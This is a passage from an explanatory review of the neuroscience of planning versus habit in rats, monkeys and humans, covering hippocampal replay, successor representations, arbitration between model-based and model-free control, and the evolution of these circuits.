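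The team measured how closely firing rose and fell together in every pair of one hippocampal and one striatal cell. After removing whatever pattern was already present during rest before the run, they found that the pattern across pairs on the track explained an average of 9.7% of the pattern during later rest, compared with 1.4% when they swapped the two rest periods as a control. The average was 22.9% for pairs of a place cell and a striatal cell that responded at the wells. No other combination of these properties gave a significant result.

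Of these place-and-reward pairs, 47 had clear timing both on the track and during later rest. In 43 of them, the two cells fired in the same order both times, and in 36 of those 43 the hippocampal cell fired first. The average gap shrank from about half a second on the track to about 50 milliseconds during rest. Some pairs that had fired several seconds apart on the track also fired close together during rest. Such short gaps could help the striatum learn which places lead to a reward.

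The hippocampal cell might fire first in replay only because it fired first on the track. A rat passes through other places on its way to a well, so a place cell will often fire before a reward cell, and forward replay would preserve that order whichever region started it. But across all recorded pairs, the striatal cell fired first more often, and the pairs in which it did showed weaker replay. This favours the idea that the hippocampus leads. Another region could still drive both, with a longer delay to the striatum, and Lansink and colleagues did not test this by interfering with either region.

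Later work connects joint replay to what the rats expected. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* looked for striatal cells that fired in the two seconds before a rat reached a reward site, before it could know whether it would be rewarded. As the title states, such signals biased the replay.

Joint replay during rest is better evidence for learning values than for planning, because a rat could be using it only to update stored values, as in Mattar and Daw's scheme. But the same fibres could also carry a prediction from the hippocampus to the striatum while the rat is deciding, so an animal that had them for learning would already have some of the connections it needs for planning.

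### The orbitofrontal cortex after a missed meal

The valuation circuit can also represent an option that the animal has turned down. In *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, Steiner and Redish (2014) distinguish disappointment, when an animal gets less than it expected, from regret, when it recognises that another action would have been better. They used the Restaurant Row task, with electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum of four rats, according to National Geographic (2014).

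In the important trials, a rat skipped a short wait for food and then faced a long wait at the next restaurant. Science News' *Rats feel regret, experiment finds* describes a rat that gave up banana and then had to wait for cherry. Its neurons fired as though it were back at the banana restaurant. Bad luck alone did not produce this effect, which was absent when a rat met an equally bad offer after choosing correctly at the previous restaurant. Redish said in Medical Xpress' *Study reveals rats show regret* (2014) that the orbitofrontal activity represented the action the rat should have taken more than the food it had missed.

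The rats also tended to look back towards the restaurant they had skipped, and they were more likely to accept the bad offer. Huynh and colleagues report that people in the version of the task with videos and candy were less likely to accept it. This difference makes it hard to say what the behaviour reveals about regret as a feeling. The recordings matter for planning whether or not rats feel regret, because a planner also has to represent actions it is not taking.

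A planner has to assign value to predicted outcomes before it chooses. Stott and Redish (2014), in *A functional difference in information processing between orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum*, recorded from both regions while rats chose between rewards of different sizes and delays. The ventral striatum signalled reward before the rats decided, but the orbitofrontal cortex did so only afterwards. *The Road Not Taken* also found that the orbitofrontal reward signal increased after a rat changed direction at a choice point. The signal reflected reward in general and did not identify a particular flavour.

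On these tasks, the orbitofrontal cortex seems to become active too late to compare the options, and may instead help the rat learn from the result. Under the standard update rule, a rat that skips banana and then gets a bad cherry offer learns nothing about banana from that offer. But if the rat can represent what it should have done, it could raise the value of accepting banana without having to try it.

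### Disrupting prefrontal cortex and thalamus

The cutting test requires observing what happens when the connection fails, and none of these recordings shows that. Researchers have come closest by disturbing the medial prefrontal cortex and its links to the hippocampus.

Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019) disrupted the medial prefrontal cortex of rats performing the Restaurant Row task. The rats showed less VTE, and their hippocampal theta sequences changed, mainly in the early part of each sequence, which represents positions near the rat. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps to start the sequences. But disrupting the whole region could have affected the rats' choices in many ways besides weakening the region's link to the hippocampus.

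The *nucleus reuniens*, a small group of neurons in the thalamus near the brain's midline, is a more selective target. It connects to both the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. In *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony*, Stout, Hallock and colleagues (2022) trained nine rats to alternate between the two arms of a T-maze, with a 30-second wait between trials, and then silenced the reuniens with muscimol.

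The researchers expected the rats to look back and forth (VTE) less, but VTE did not change significantly. However, the rats made more mistakes, whether or not they paused to look. On trials with VTE, the confidence interval for the drop in accuracy ran from 1.6 to 48.5 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Rats often went back to an arm where they had just found no reward, and some did so even after looking both ways.

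The team also measured *theta coherence*, or how consistently the theta rhythms in two regions stay in step. When the reuniens was silent, coherence between the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus fell during VTE, but the researchers detected no drop on other trials. They conclude that the rats were trying to deliberate but failing because the two regions could not coordinate properly.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a successful cut, because the rats still paused but chose worse. But as with disrupted ripples, they may have chosen worse only because they forgot which arm they had just visited, as Stout and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy also fell on trials without VTE, as expected if the rats had a general memory problem.

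Eschenko (2026) gives another reason to think the reuniens does more than relay signals. As rats learned a complex maze over several days, the hippocampus gained influence over the reuniens, while the reuniens lost influence over the hippocampus. The prefrontal cortex did not gain influence over the reuniens in the same way. Influence here is a statistical measure of how much one region's activity helps predict another's, so these results don't prove causation. They do suggest that learning changes how the regions interact, even if the fibres between them stay the same.

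### A weaker goal signal and unchanged choices

*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (Golipour, Ito and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of what the reuniens does to the hippocampus. The team recorded 1,861 CA1 neurons from nine rats on a two-metre track with ten water wells. The rats had to visit three wells in sequence, one at each end and one in between. The middle goal stayed at the same well for a block of 4 to 15 trials, moved to another well for the second block, and returned to the original well for the third.

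The hippocampal map hardly changed when the goal moved. A decoder trained separately on each block located the rats with an average error of 12.7 cm, compared with 12.6 cm for one trained on all the blocks together. But about 40% of the cells that kept the same place preference changed their firing rate depending on which wells were the current goals.

The hippocampus can represent the goal without disturbing the map. In an imaginary example, two cells both fire when the rat is 80 cm along the track. With the first set of goals, cell A fires 10 times a second and cell B 14 times. With the second set, the rates swap. The total is 24 in both cases, so another circuit could read the place from it. That circuit could read the set of goals from the difference, A minus B, which changes from −4 to 4.

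The goals also affected the place-cell sequences just before a journey. Before a trip to the middle goal, the sequences mostly covered the stretch up to that goal, and coverage dropped sharply beyond it. When the goal moved, more sequences covered the area near its new position.

The researchers then used light to silence neurons in the reuniens of four of the rats. The map's decoding error did not change significantly (11.9 cm with silencing, 10.9 cm without). The goal signal became weaker, and the accuracy of a decoder that identified the current set of goals from 150 cells fell from 72.8% to 65.6%. Sequences preceding a journey were about as frequent and as long as they were without silencing, but those preceding trips to the middle goal were less concentrated on the path to it.

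Silencing did not detectably worsen the rats' choices. They chose correctly 89.5% of the time without it and 86.5% with it, and ran at about the same speed. The experiment shows that the reuniens contributes to goal coding but is not needed for the map. It does not show that the rats used this goal coding to choose.

The rats may not have needed the hippocampus for this task. Golipour and colleagues point out that rats can learn and perform this kind of task with hippocampal damage. Performance depends instead on the orbitofrontal cortex and on dopamine in the *nucleus accumbens*, the main part of the ventral striatum. A rat that has just found water at the fifth well can return there on the next round. The silencing also removed only part of the goal signal, so the rest might have been enough. Testing whether planning needs this connection would require a task that rats fail without a hippocampus.

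The reuniens experiments mainly concern how goals influence the hippocampal map, so even a harmful effect in such a task would leave part of the assembly claim untested. A planner also needs the map's predictions to reach circuits that assign value. A better target for testing this would be the fibres from the hippocampal formation to the ventral striatum. An experimenter could silence them during a well-fed rat's pauses in the two-arm maze and leave them active the rest of the time.

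### Adding up expected visits

An animal can get much of the benefit of a map without simulating routes. A *successor representation* stores, for each place, how often the animal can expect to visit every other place from there, with later visits counting for less. The value of a place is then a sum over all the places the animal might reach:

value = sum of (expected visits × reward per visit)

Suppose a rat at a fork expects 0.6 visits to one well, which is worth 1, and 0.3 visits to another, which is worth 3. The value of being at the fork is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.5. If the rat learns that the second well has dried up, the value drops to 0.6 at once, because the rat can use the new reward without changing its expected visits.

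A new wall is harder to adjust to. Suppose it blocks the second well, and all the rat's visits now go to the first. The correct value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the rat still calculates 1.5 from its old expectations. If it updates its expected visits by a tenth of the error on each trip, it needs seven trips to halve the mistake. A planner that knew about the wall could work out the new route immediately.

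The stored visits also depend on the rat's old habits. Suppose one door leads to the two-arm maze and another to a well worth 2. The rat has always turned left in the maze, so it expects one visit to the food and none to the water if it takes the first door. After the meal, it values that door at 1 and chooses the well. A planner would go through the first door and turn right for water worth 3.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed that place cells carry a successor representation, in which each cell represents expected future visits to one place. If a rat runs one way along a corridor through A, B and C, and each extra step halves the weight of a future visit, the cell for C would have an activity of 1 at C, 0.5 at B and 0.25 at A. Its activity would spread backwards from C as the rat learned the route, and place cells do tend to extend their firing in this direction with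 experience. This supports the theory, though a cell could also start to fire earlier because cells for neighbouring places had formed stronger connections.

Russek and colleagues (2017) worked out how this kind of map could be combined with model-free control. If hippocampal cells already represent expected visits, the striatum only has to learn how much each place is worth. A striatal neuron could calculate the value as a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a calculation neurons already do. Dopamine could adjust those weights through the same reward prediction error used to learn stored values. In one of their models, replay also updates the expected visits during rest, which helps when a route changes.

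The assembly claim requires a partial connection to be useful. An animal with a successor representation would benefit from a link from the hippocampus to the striatum even if it never compared imagined routes, and the link would not need to deliver each sequence at exactly the right moment. Later changes could have allowed the same fibres to carry predictions about one option and then another. This is one of the better arguments that planning could have developed gradually.

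The successor representation also makes devaluation a less decisive test of planning. In the two-arm maze, a left turn leads to one visit to food and a right turn to one visit to water. A rat with a successor representation would multiply these expected visits by the new values, 1 for food and 3 for water, and go right immediately, just as a planner would. But it would still have to know that a meal eaten elsewhere had made the food in the left arm less valuable. If its striatum had only learned a fixed weight for that place, the rat would go left as usual. Something has to connect the particular food there with the rat's present hunger. The orbitofrontal cortex is one candidate, since some of its neurons track particular expected outcomes.

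The original theory needs additions. Yamazaki (2026) notes that existing models assume place cells cover an environment evenly, whereas real place cells can cluster around rewards and objects. Yamazaki's model forms its map from spatial and motivational inputs, then passes the map to one component that learns values and another that learns actions. The model can navigate to goals and reproduces the clustering of place cells near rewards. But if reward information helps form the map, it is harder to treat prediction and valuation as separate parts that evolution later joined.

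### Whether prediction and value were ever separate

Recordings from mice make this objection harder to dismiss. Yaghoubi and colleagues (2026) used a technique that makes active neurons glow to follow hippocampal cells for several weeks as mice learned a task with a predictable reward. Technology Networks' *Previously Unseen Learning Process Identified in the Hippocampus* reports that activity that first peaked at the reward gradually moved earlier, until it appeared before the mice reached the reward. Mark Brandon, the senior researcher, attributes this to learning from prediction errors, which researchers usually associate with dopamine and the striatum.

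A simple successor representation explains only some of this. In the corridor example, activity for C spreads back to A and B but remains strongest at C, whereas in the mice the peak moved. That shift looks more like the reward prediction error, which disappears at an expected reward and appears at whatever first predicts it. So the hippocampus may compute some of what the valuation circuit is supposed to compute under the assembly claim.

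A cell can predict that a reward is coming without representing its worth. It might fire because the mouse is about to reach a certain place, or about to start drinking. An experimenter could test this by tripling the reward without changing its location or timing. Once the mice had learned about the change, the cell should respond more strongly if it represents value, but not if it represents only arrival. Comparing a hungry mouse with a full one would be a similar test.

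Replay's bias towards rewarded places also mixes prediction with value, but perhaps not throughout the hippocampus. *Remembering rewarding futures* reviews evidence for this bias in CA1. CA3 cells are also more active during ripples after a reward, but the increase is no larger for cells that represent places near the reward. Since CA3 feeds into CA1, the hippocampus might partly separate prediction from valuation by first producing possible paths without much regard to value and then favouring the rewarding ones.

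In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, Kleinman and Foster (2025) silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain while rats experienced changes in reward. Ripples still became more common where the reward had increased, but they also became much more common where it had not changed. Dopamine therefore seems to help confine the extra ripples to the location of the increased reward, though the hippocampus must also get information about reward from another source.

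This evidence counts against a simple version of the assembly claim, in which one circuit represented only places, another represented only rewards, and evolution then connected them. It counts less against a version in which the two functions shared some cells but could still change independently. Golipour and colleagues found such independence when they weakened the goal signal in CA1 without detectably damaging the map.

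Dopamine's effect on ripples also fits the idea that reward signals reached the hippocampus and marked useful memories before any path back from the hippocampus was strong enough for planning. Finding a living species in which rewards affect hippocampal activity but the hippocampus has little influence on the striatum would support that order.

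## Two kinds of control and how the brain weighs them

An animal that can plan still has its stored values, and arbitration determines how much weight the planned and stored values each get. In the two-arm maze just after the meal, if the planner's value has weight w, the left arm is worth 4 − 3w and the right arm 3, so the rat switches to the right arm at once when w is above one third.

### Control by the more certain system

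In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain runs two controllers and uses whichever has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. One controller, which they linked mainly to the prefrontal cortex, searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes. The other looks up stored values and depends on the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum.

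Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, which is different from randomness in the reward. Suppose an animal starts with no idea how often pressing a lever brings a reward, and gets 5 rewards from 10 presses. It should estimate the chance of a reward at 50%, give or take about 14 percentage points. After 500 rewards from 1,000 presses, its estimate should still be 50%, but give or take only 1.6 points. The animal now knows the lever's value well, even though it can't predict the result of the next press any better than before.

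The two controllers' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. Stored values update slowly because information about a reward has to pass back through the earlier actions one step at a time. Old experience also becomes less useful if the world may have changed. A planner uses each experience more fully, since learning what a lever does immediately changes the value of every action that leads to the lever. But no animal can follow every branch of a large tree of possible actions, so each further step of search adds some error.

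This could explain when rats act from habit. Long training can make them insensitive to devaluation, but there are two exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. So does the act of entering the food tray, which comes right before eating. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern in Daw and colleagues' simulations:

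| Action and training | Planner's uncertainty | Uncertainty of stored value | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, short training | 0.030 | 0.040 | Planner |
| Lever press, long training | 0.020 | 0.017 | Stored value |
| Entering the food tray, long training | 0.015 | 0.017 | Planner |
| Lever press, long training, two actions and two foods | 0.022 | 0.026 | Planner |

The planner is more certain about the food tray than about the lever because it has one fewer step to search. Having two actions gives the rat less experience with each, which harms the stored values more than the planner's estimates because the stored values use experience less efficiently.

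The model's match to these results is only moderately impressive, because Daw and colleagues already knew the results and aimed to reproduce their general pattern. The evidence on the food tray is also weak, because the effect in the experiment they drew on was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

Lesions provide better evidence for two controllers. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum or its dopamine supply, rats stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. After damage to the dorsomedial striatum, the basolateral amygdala or the prelimbic part of the prefrontal cortex, rats act from habit even after moderate training. Damage to the infralimbic cortex, a neighbouring prefrontal region, makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, so they must still have known what the lever delivered while they were acting from habit. The infralimbic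 cortex may therefore help determine which controller guides behaviour.

Arbitration by uncertainty fails to detect the change in value in the two-arm maze. The meal makes the stored value of the left arm wrong, but the rat's uncertainty about it doesn't rise because the rat hasn't been down that arm since. A well-trained rat, whose uncertainty was already low, would therefore still go left.

### Rewards after a rare transition

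Devaluation shows which controller is in charge at one moment, but not how much each contributes over many choices. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* introduced a task that can measure this, now usually called the *two-step task*. Seventeen people did 201 trials each in a brain scanner. On each trial, they first chose between two boxes, A and B, marked with Tibetan characters. Box A led to a pink pair of options 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. They then chose one option from the pair and either won money or didn't. Each of the four options' chances of paying drifted separately and slowly between 25% and 75%.

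Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on blue, picks an option there and wins. All values were 0.5 beforehand, and a win moves a value one fifth of the way to 1. A model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.5, so it chooses A again. A planner raises the value of the blue option to 0.6 and then works out how best to get back to it:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

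The planner therefore switches to B, even though A has just led to a win. After a common transition, both learners would do the same thing:

| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Common transition, no win | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches to B | Repeats A |

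The participants' choices fell between these two patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this effect was smaller after a rare transition. When the researchers fitted a weighted mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weight on the planner was 39%.

A rat with that weight would switch at once in the two-arm maze, because left would be worth 4 − 3 × 0.39 = 2.83. But in the example with the boxes, someone with that weight would repeat A, valuing it at 0.57 and B at 0.53. The weight would have to exceed 71% for B to have the higher value. The same weight can therefore produce behavior that looks like planning in one task and like habit in another.

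In the scans, the reward prediction error in the ventral striatum reflected a mixture of stored and planned values, and the planned part tended to be larger in people whose choices were more model-based. This complicated the idea of two separate systems, because a purely model-free learner's error should have reflected stored values alone. This may be because the planner helps to train the stored values, so that planned choices later become habits. But brain scans measure blood oxygen, which depends on more than dopamine, so the planned part of the signal may have come from other inputs to the striatum.

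This experiment measured the mixture of the two kinds of control but didn't test how the brain sets it. The fitted weight differed between people and stayed the same throughout each person's session.

### Judging reliability from recent errors

Tracking the uncertainty of every action would take a lot of computation, which is a drawback in a process meant to save effort. In 2014, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty tested a method that needs less computation, in which the brain judges each system by its recent errors.

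A model-free learner's error is the reward prediction error. A planner also makes a *state prediction error*, which is 1 minus the probability it gave to whatever happened next. If someone correctly expects a left turn to lead to one room 90% of the time and another room 10% of the time, the error is 0.1 on most trials and 0.9 on the rest, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the two rooms are equally likely, the error is always 0.5, so the planner counts as less reliable and control should shift towards stored values.

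In the task described in *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (Heo, Sung and Lee, 2021), participants made two choices in a row to collect coloured coins. The transition probabilities were 90/10 in some periods and 50/50 in others. On some trials only coins of one colour had value, and on others all colours did.

In the arbitration model, the two reliabilities set the rates at which control passes between the systems. Suppose a is the rate at which control passes to the planner and b is the rate at which it passes back. After each trial, the weight w changes by

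a(1 − w) − bw

If a and b stay the same, w settles at a/(a + b). A rat in the two-arm maze might start with w = 0.1. On its first trip after the meal it expects 4 and gets 1, and this large reward prediction error makes its stored values look unreliable. If a is now 0.3 and b is 0.1, w rises by 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.26, to 0.36. The stored value of left has fallen to 3.7, so the combined value is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 3.7 = 2.73, and the rat goes right. It has wasted one trip, while a rat whose w stays at 0.1 wastes three. It can't avoid that first trip, because it has no prediction error to learn from until it gets the smaller reward.

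Lee and colleagues found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, low on the outer side of the frontal lobe, tracked the reliability of both systems. Kim and colleagues later replicated this and found that the activity most closely matched the reliability of the more reliable system at the time. Heo and colleagues scanned 28 people and found the same signal there and in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain.

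The region could not choose between the two systems using only a signal of the higher reliability. If one system has a reliability of 0.8 and the other 0.3, that signal is 0.8 regardless of which system is more reliable. The region would also need a separate reliability signal for each system, and Kim and colleagues found those there. All these findings are correlations, so they don't show that the region controls the mixture.

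Judging a planner by its errors also mixes up ignorance of the world with the world's randomness, which Daw, Niv and Dayan kept apart. Someone who knows that a turn leads to two rooms equally often has a perfect model of that turn, but their predictions are still off by 0.5 on average. This may do little harm in practice, because planning is worth less when actions have unpredictable results. Even a perfect planner taking that turn would reach the room it wants only half the time.

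### More options can mean more planning

Kim and colleagues expected that people would give up planning as a task became more complicated. In their 2019 experiment, 24 participants made two choices in a row to win silver, red or blue tokens. The tokens' values changed on every trial, so a token worth 9 cents on one trial might be worth 1 cent on the next. The second choice had either two or four options, and each choice led to one of two possible next states, with probabilities of either 90/10 or 50/50.

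Contrary to what the researchers expected, having more options pushed people towards planning in the best-fitting of 117 versions of the model. People moved back towards stored values when the transitions were unpredictable, and most of all when there were also many options. The effect of having more options also appeared in the choices themselves, which matched an ideal planner's more often when there were four options, after a correction for the number of options.

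This fits Daw, Niv and Dayan's account quite well. If someone reaches the second choice 100 times and tries the options equally often, they try each option 50 times if there are two, but only 25 times if there are four. Having less experience with each option reduces the accuracy of stored values more than the accuracy of planning, as in the rats with two actions and two foods. But Kim and colleagues made the tree wider without making it deeper. On the 2005 account, extra steps add error to a search, so people might still give up planning when they have to look many moves ahead.

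### The two-step task in a maze

In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, Hasz and Redish (2018) built the task as a maze with two T-junctions in a row. A left turn at the first junction led to one version of the second junction 80% of the time, and a right turn led to the other version 80% of the time. Both versions were in the same place, and sounds and pictures indicated which one the rat was in. Each of the four final choices led to food after its own delay, which drifted between 1 and 30 seconds.

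Seven rats ran 26,481 laps. They waited 3.3 seconds less on average than they would have by choosing at random, so they had learned something. A mixture of planning and stored values explained their choices better than either did alone, with about 65% of the weight on planning. Hasz and Redish describe their results as consistent with human studies in which stored values had more weight, but in their own estimate planning had more. Other researchers who used their own versions of the task found that rodents mostly planned.

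The 65% figure is uncertain because Hasz and Redish had trouble fitting the models, and they called the estimated learning rates "suspiciously low". The rate for the second junction was about 0.0013. At that rate, a rat that went to one feeder with a constant delay on all 74 laps of an average session would correct only 9% of its initial error about that delay. Some rats also preferred certain feeders regardless of the delay, which neither kind of learner would do.

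The rats' hesitation (VTE) at the first junction became less common as they repeated the same pair of turns, and their paths became more regular. At the second junction, repetition had no clear effect, but VTE increased after a rare transition. Hasz and Redish suggest that the surprise interrupted a routine and made the rat deliberate. Alternatively, a rat that suddenly hears the wrong sound might just be looking around to find out where it is.

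They also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that silencing the dorsal hippocampus impaired model-based choices in a simpler two-step task. This result links the hippocampus to planning more directly than the reuniens experiment with ten water wells, because rats can do that task without a hippocampus. But as with muscimol in the open arena, the result can't show whether the rats needed replay, theta sequences or just the map.

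### Arbitration without a planner

Brains may also need to arbitrate between two kinds of stored value. Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, studied monkeys that chose between two pictures on a screen. In some blocks of trials, one picture was rewarded more often wherever it appeared, while in others, one side of the screen was rewarded more often whatever picture was there. The monkeys had to work out which kind of block they were in, and partway through the block the better and worse options swapped. A monkey could learn the value of each picture (*stimulus-based learning*) or of looking to each side (*action-based learning*). Neither requires predicting what an action leads to, so the experiment doesn't test arbitration between planning and habit.

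The team compared intact monkeys with four with damage to the amygdala and three with damage to the ventral striatum. They fitted a model in which the balance between the two kinds of learning was set by a weight that changed from trial to trial. In intact monkeys, the weight came to move faster towards the kind of learning that suited the block. In monkeys with amygdala damage, it moved no faster towards the right kind than towards the wrong one. Damage to the ventral striatum mainly weakened what the monkeys learned about pictures.

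Woo and colleagues conclude that the amygdala helps with arbitration itself, because a role only in learning about pictures would not explain the results. Monkeys with amygdala damage did worse than those with striatal damage when only pictures ever mattered, but did better than them in picture blocks when these were mixed with side blocks. The amygdala group was also impaired in the side blocks, where the pictures were irrelevant. However, the groups were small, and much of the argument depends on the fitted model.

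They also found that the size of the reward prediction error was a poorer guide to reliability than the value a system gave to the chosen option. Suppose stimulus-based learning has correctly learned that a picture brings a reward 80% of the time, while action-based learning has found no pattern and expects a 50% chance of reward. When the picture brings no reward, the better system's error is 0.8 and the worse system's is 0.5, so the better system looks less reliable. Over many trials, the better system's average error is 0.32, clearly below 0.5. But if the picture brings a reward only 60% of the time, that average rises to 0.48, and the two systems are almost impossible to tell apart by their errors. Their predicted values, 0.6 and 0.5, are easier to distinguish.

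People also seem to arbitrate between learning from their own experience and learning from watching others. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues tested this online with groups of 126 and 493 people in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (2024). Many participants shifted towards whichever source was more predictable at the time. Others used a fixed mixture of the two, relied on one throughout, or didn't seem to learn at all.

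Because of this variety, averages can mislead. If half of a group always planned and the other half never did, the group's average weight would be 50% even though nobody used both kinds of control. The original two-step study largely avoided this problem by fitting each participant's data separately, but only 7 of its 17 participants individually showed clear signs of both kinds.

### Other explanations for mixed behaviour

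A model-free learner can look like a planner if it distinguishes between enough situations. Hasz and Redish note that Akam and colleagues made this point about the two-step task in 2015. In the two-arm maze, for example, a rat that had often visited both hungry and full could store two values for the left arm, 4 when hungry and 1 when full. After a meal it would go right at once, without predicting anything.

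The same trick works in the two-step task. In a simpler version with one option in each colour, the blue option might win either 75% or 25% of the time, with both rates equally likely. A win on blue makes the higher rate three times as likely as the lower one, so the expected chance of another win is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If pink wins 50% of the time on average, choosing B then wins 59% of the time and choosing A wins 54%. A learner could discover this by trial and error and store the rule "after a win on blue, choose B". It would then switch from A to B after a rare win, as a planner does.

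But such a learner needs a lot of practice. It has to keep eight values, one for each box after each combination of colour and outcome. It would have to try each box about 200 times in each situation, or 1,600 trials altogether, to reduce the random error in its estimates to about the difference between 59% and 54%. People in the original study did 201 trials, so this is an unlikely explanation for their planning. Hasz and Redish's rats averaged about 3,800 laps each, so it is a much more serious possibility for animals. Pereira and colleagues had already found mice using such habits.

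Kim and colleagues' results show that the boundary between the two kinds of control can easily shift. In their best-fitting model, the model-free learner kept separate values depending on which token was currently worth most. This let it respond to a change of goal, which researchers usually take as a sign of planning, but it couldn't respond correctly to a goal it had never had before.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take a planner with a wrong model of the task for a model-free learner. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received clearer instructions for the two-step task behaved almost entirely like planners. This suggests that some of the apparently habitual behavior in earlier studies came from people who misunderstood the task.

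Even someone who understands the task can make this kind of choice at first. Participants in the original study knew that each box led mainly to one colour, but had to find out which. If A leads to blue on the first trial, a planner should think it 70% likely that A is the box for blue, and so expect A to lead to blue 58% of the time and B 42%. After a win on blue, A is worth 0.558 and B 0.542, so the planner repeats A. An observer who knew that the transition was rare would count this as a sign of habit. A careful participant should soon learn which box is which, but someone who misunderstood the instructions could go on choosing this way.

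People may also have had little reason to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task lacked an incentive for model-based control. If the best pink option wins 60% of the time and the best blue option 50%, choosing the right box raises the chance of winning only from 53% to 57%. The median weight of 39% may therefore reflect what was worth the effort in this task more than how human brains divide control in general.

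Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued in 2020 that the division into two kinds of control is too coarse. Some methods fall between the two, including the successor representation. Daw, Niv and Dayan describe another, in which an animal searches part of the way and then uses a stored value for the rest. Suppose the full rat stands outside the two-arm maze and can enter it or go to a well worth 2. It predicts that the door leads to the fork, and looks up the fork's stored value of 4. It goes in, but its habit is so strong that it then turns left and gets food worth 1. No single value of w describes this behavior well, because the rat planned the first step and relied on habit for the second.

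These criticisms weaken the evidence from the two-step task more than the evidence from lesions. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation after long training, and neither confusing instructions nor a lack of incentives can explain that. So the brain seems to have at least two partly separate routes to action, even if the two-step task measures their contributions poorly.

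### The price of an unreliable planner

Arbitration helps explain how planning could have evolved gradually. Early planning would probably have produced many mistakes, and an animal that always relied on it could have done worse than one that relied on habit. Those mistakes would have done much less harm to an animal that could fall back on habit.

Suppose an animal's stored values give the right choice on 90 of every 100 occasions and the wrong one on the other 10, when something has recently changed. A crude planner is right 70% of the time, whether or not anything has changed. The animal makes 90 good choices if it always relies on habit and 70 if it always follows the planner. If it uses the planner only when its stored values are out of date, it makes 90 + 7 = 97 good choices.

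The arbitration doesn't have to be very accurate either. Each time the planner takes over when the stored value was right, the animal loses 0.3 of a good choice on average, so it would take 24 such mistakes in the 90 ordinary occasions to cancel the 7 good choices gained. The planner does have to take over on at least some of the occasions when the stored value is wrong, and the calculation leaves out the time and energy that planning uses. Within those limits, even a poor planner could have been useful from the start, which meets the assembly claim's requirement that a partial connection benefit the animal.

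The argument is weaker if arbitration had to evolve along with the planner, because selection then had to supply another new part. Woo and colleagues' results in monkeys suggest that arbitration could have come first, since an animal with two kinds of stored value already benefits from arbitrating between them. Planning would then have joined as one more source of predictions. But monkeys have long had both arbitration and planning, so their brains can't show which evolved first, and arbitration between planning and habit may use different circuits from the ones Woo and colleagues studied.

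The mixed behaviour of people and rats is weaker evidence for the assembly claim than it may seem. We would expect a mixture of planning and habit if evolution had added a planner to an older habit system, but also if a single system searched ahead until more searching wasn't worth the effort, then used its stored values. In the two-arm maze, an animal with this single system would go right when it looked as far as the food and left when it didn't. Averaged over many trips, its choices could look just like those of an animal with two controllers and a fixed weight between them.

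## Which parts came first in vertebrate evolution

Comparing living species may show whether evolution added a planner to an older habit system, which experiments on rats and people alone can't do. According to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, the lines leading to lampreys and mammals split around 560 million years ago. If lampreys and rats both have a striatum with the same basic design, their common ancestor probably had one too, which would make the striatum at least 560 million years old. An ability such as planning is harder to date, because two lines of animals can evolve the same ability separately.

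### Dating an ability from living species

Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, proposes when 13 abilities first appeared on the line that led to humans, and judges each proposal by three conditions. Suppose the proposal is that planning first appeared in early mammals. Under the *in-group condition*, a wide range of mammals, including those whose lines split off early, should be able to plan using brain structures inherited from a common ancestor. Under the *out-group condition*, other animals should either be unable to plan or plan with different structures. Under the *stem-group condition*, planning should have been useful to the earliest mammals, given how they lived.

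Structures that different species inherited from a common ancestor are *homologous*, but they need not do the same job. A bird's wing and a bat's wing are both modified front legs, and the common ancestor of birds and bats had front legs but couldn't fly. Here the out-group condition allows an argument from *parsimony*, which favours the history with the fewest changes. Only two changes are needed if flight evolved once in birds and once in bats, whereas if the common ancestor had flown, lizards, turtles, crocodiles and most mammals would all have descended from animals that lost the ability. In the same way, a goldfish and a rat may have homologous hippocampal tissue without both using it to plan.

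The stem-group condition rules out very little, because almost any animal would benefit from choosing better, and researchers cannot observe extinct animals to check whether they did.

### Learning about reward in early animals

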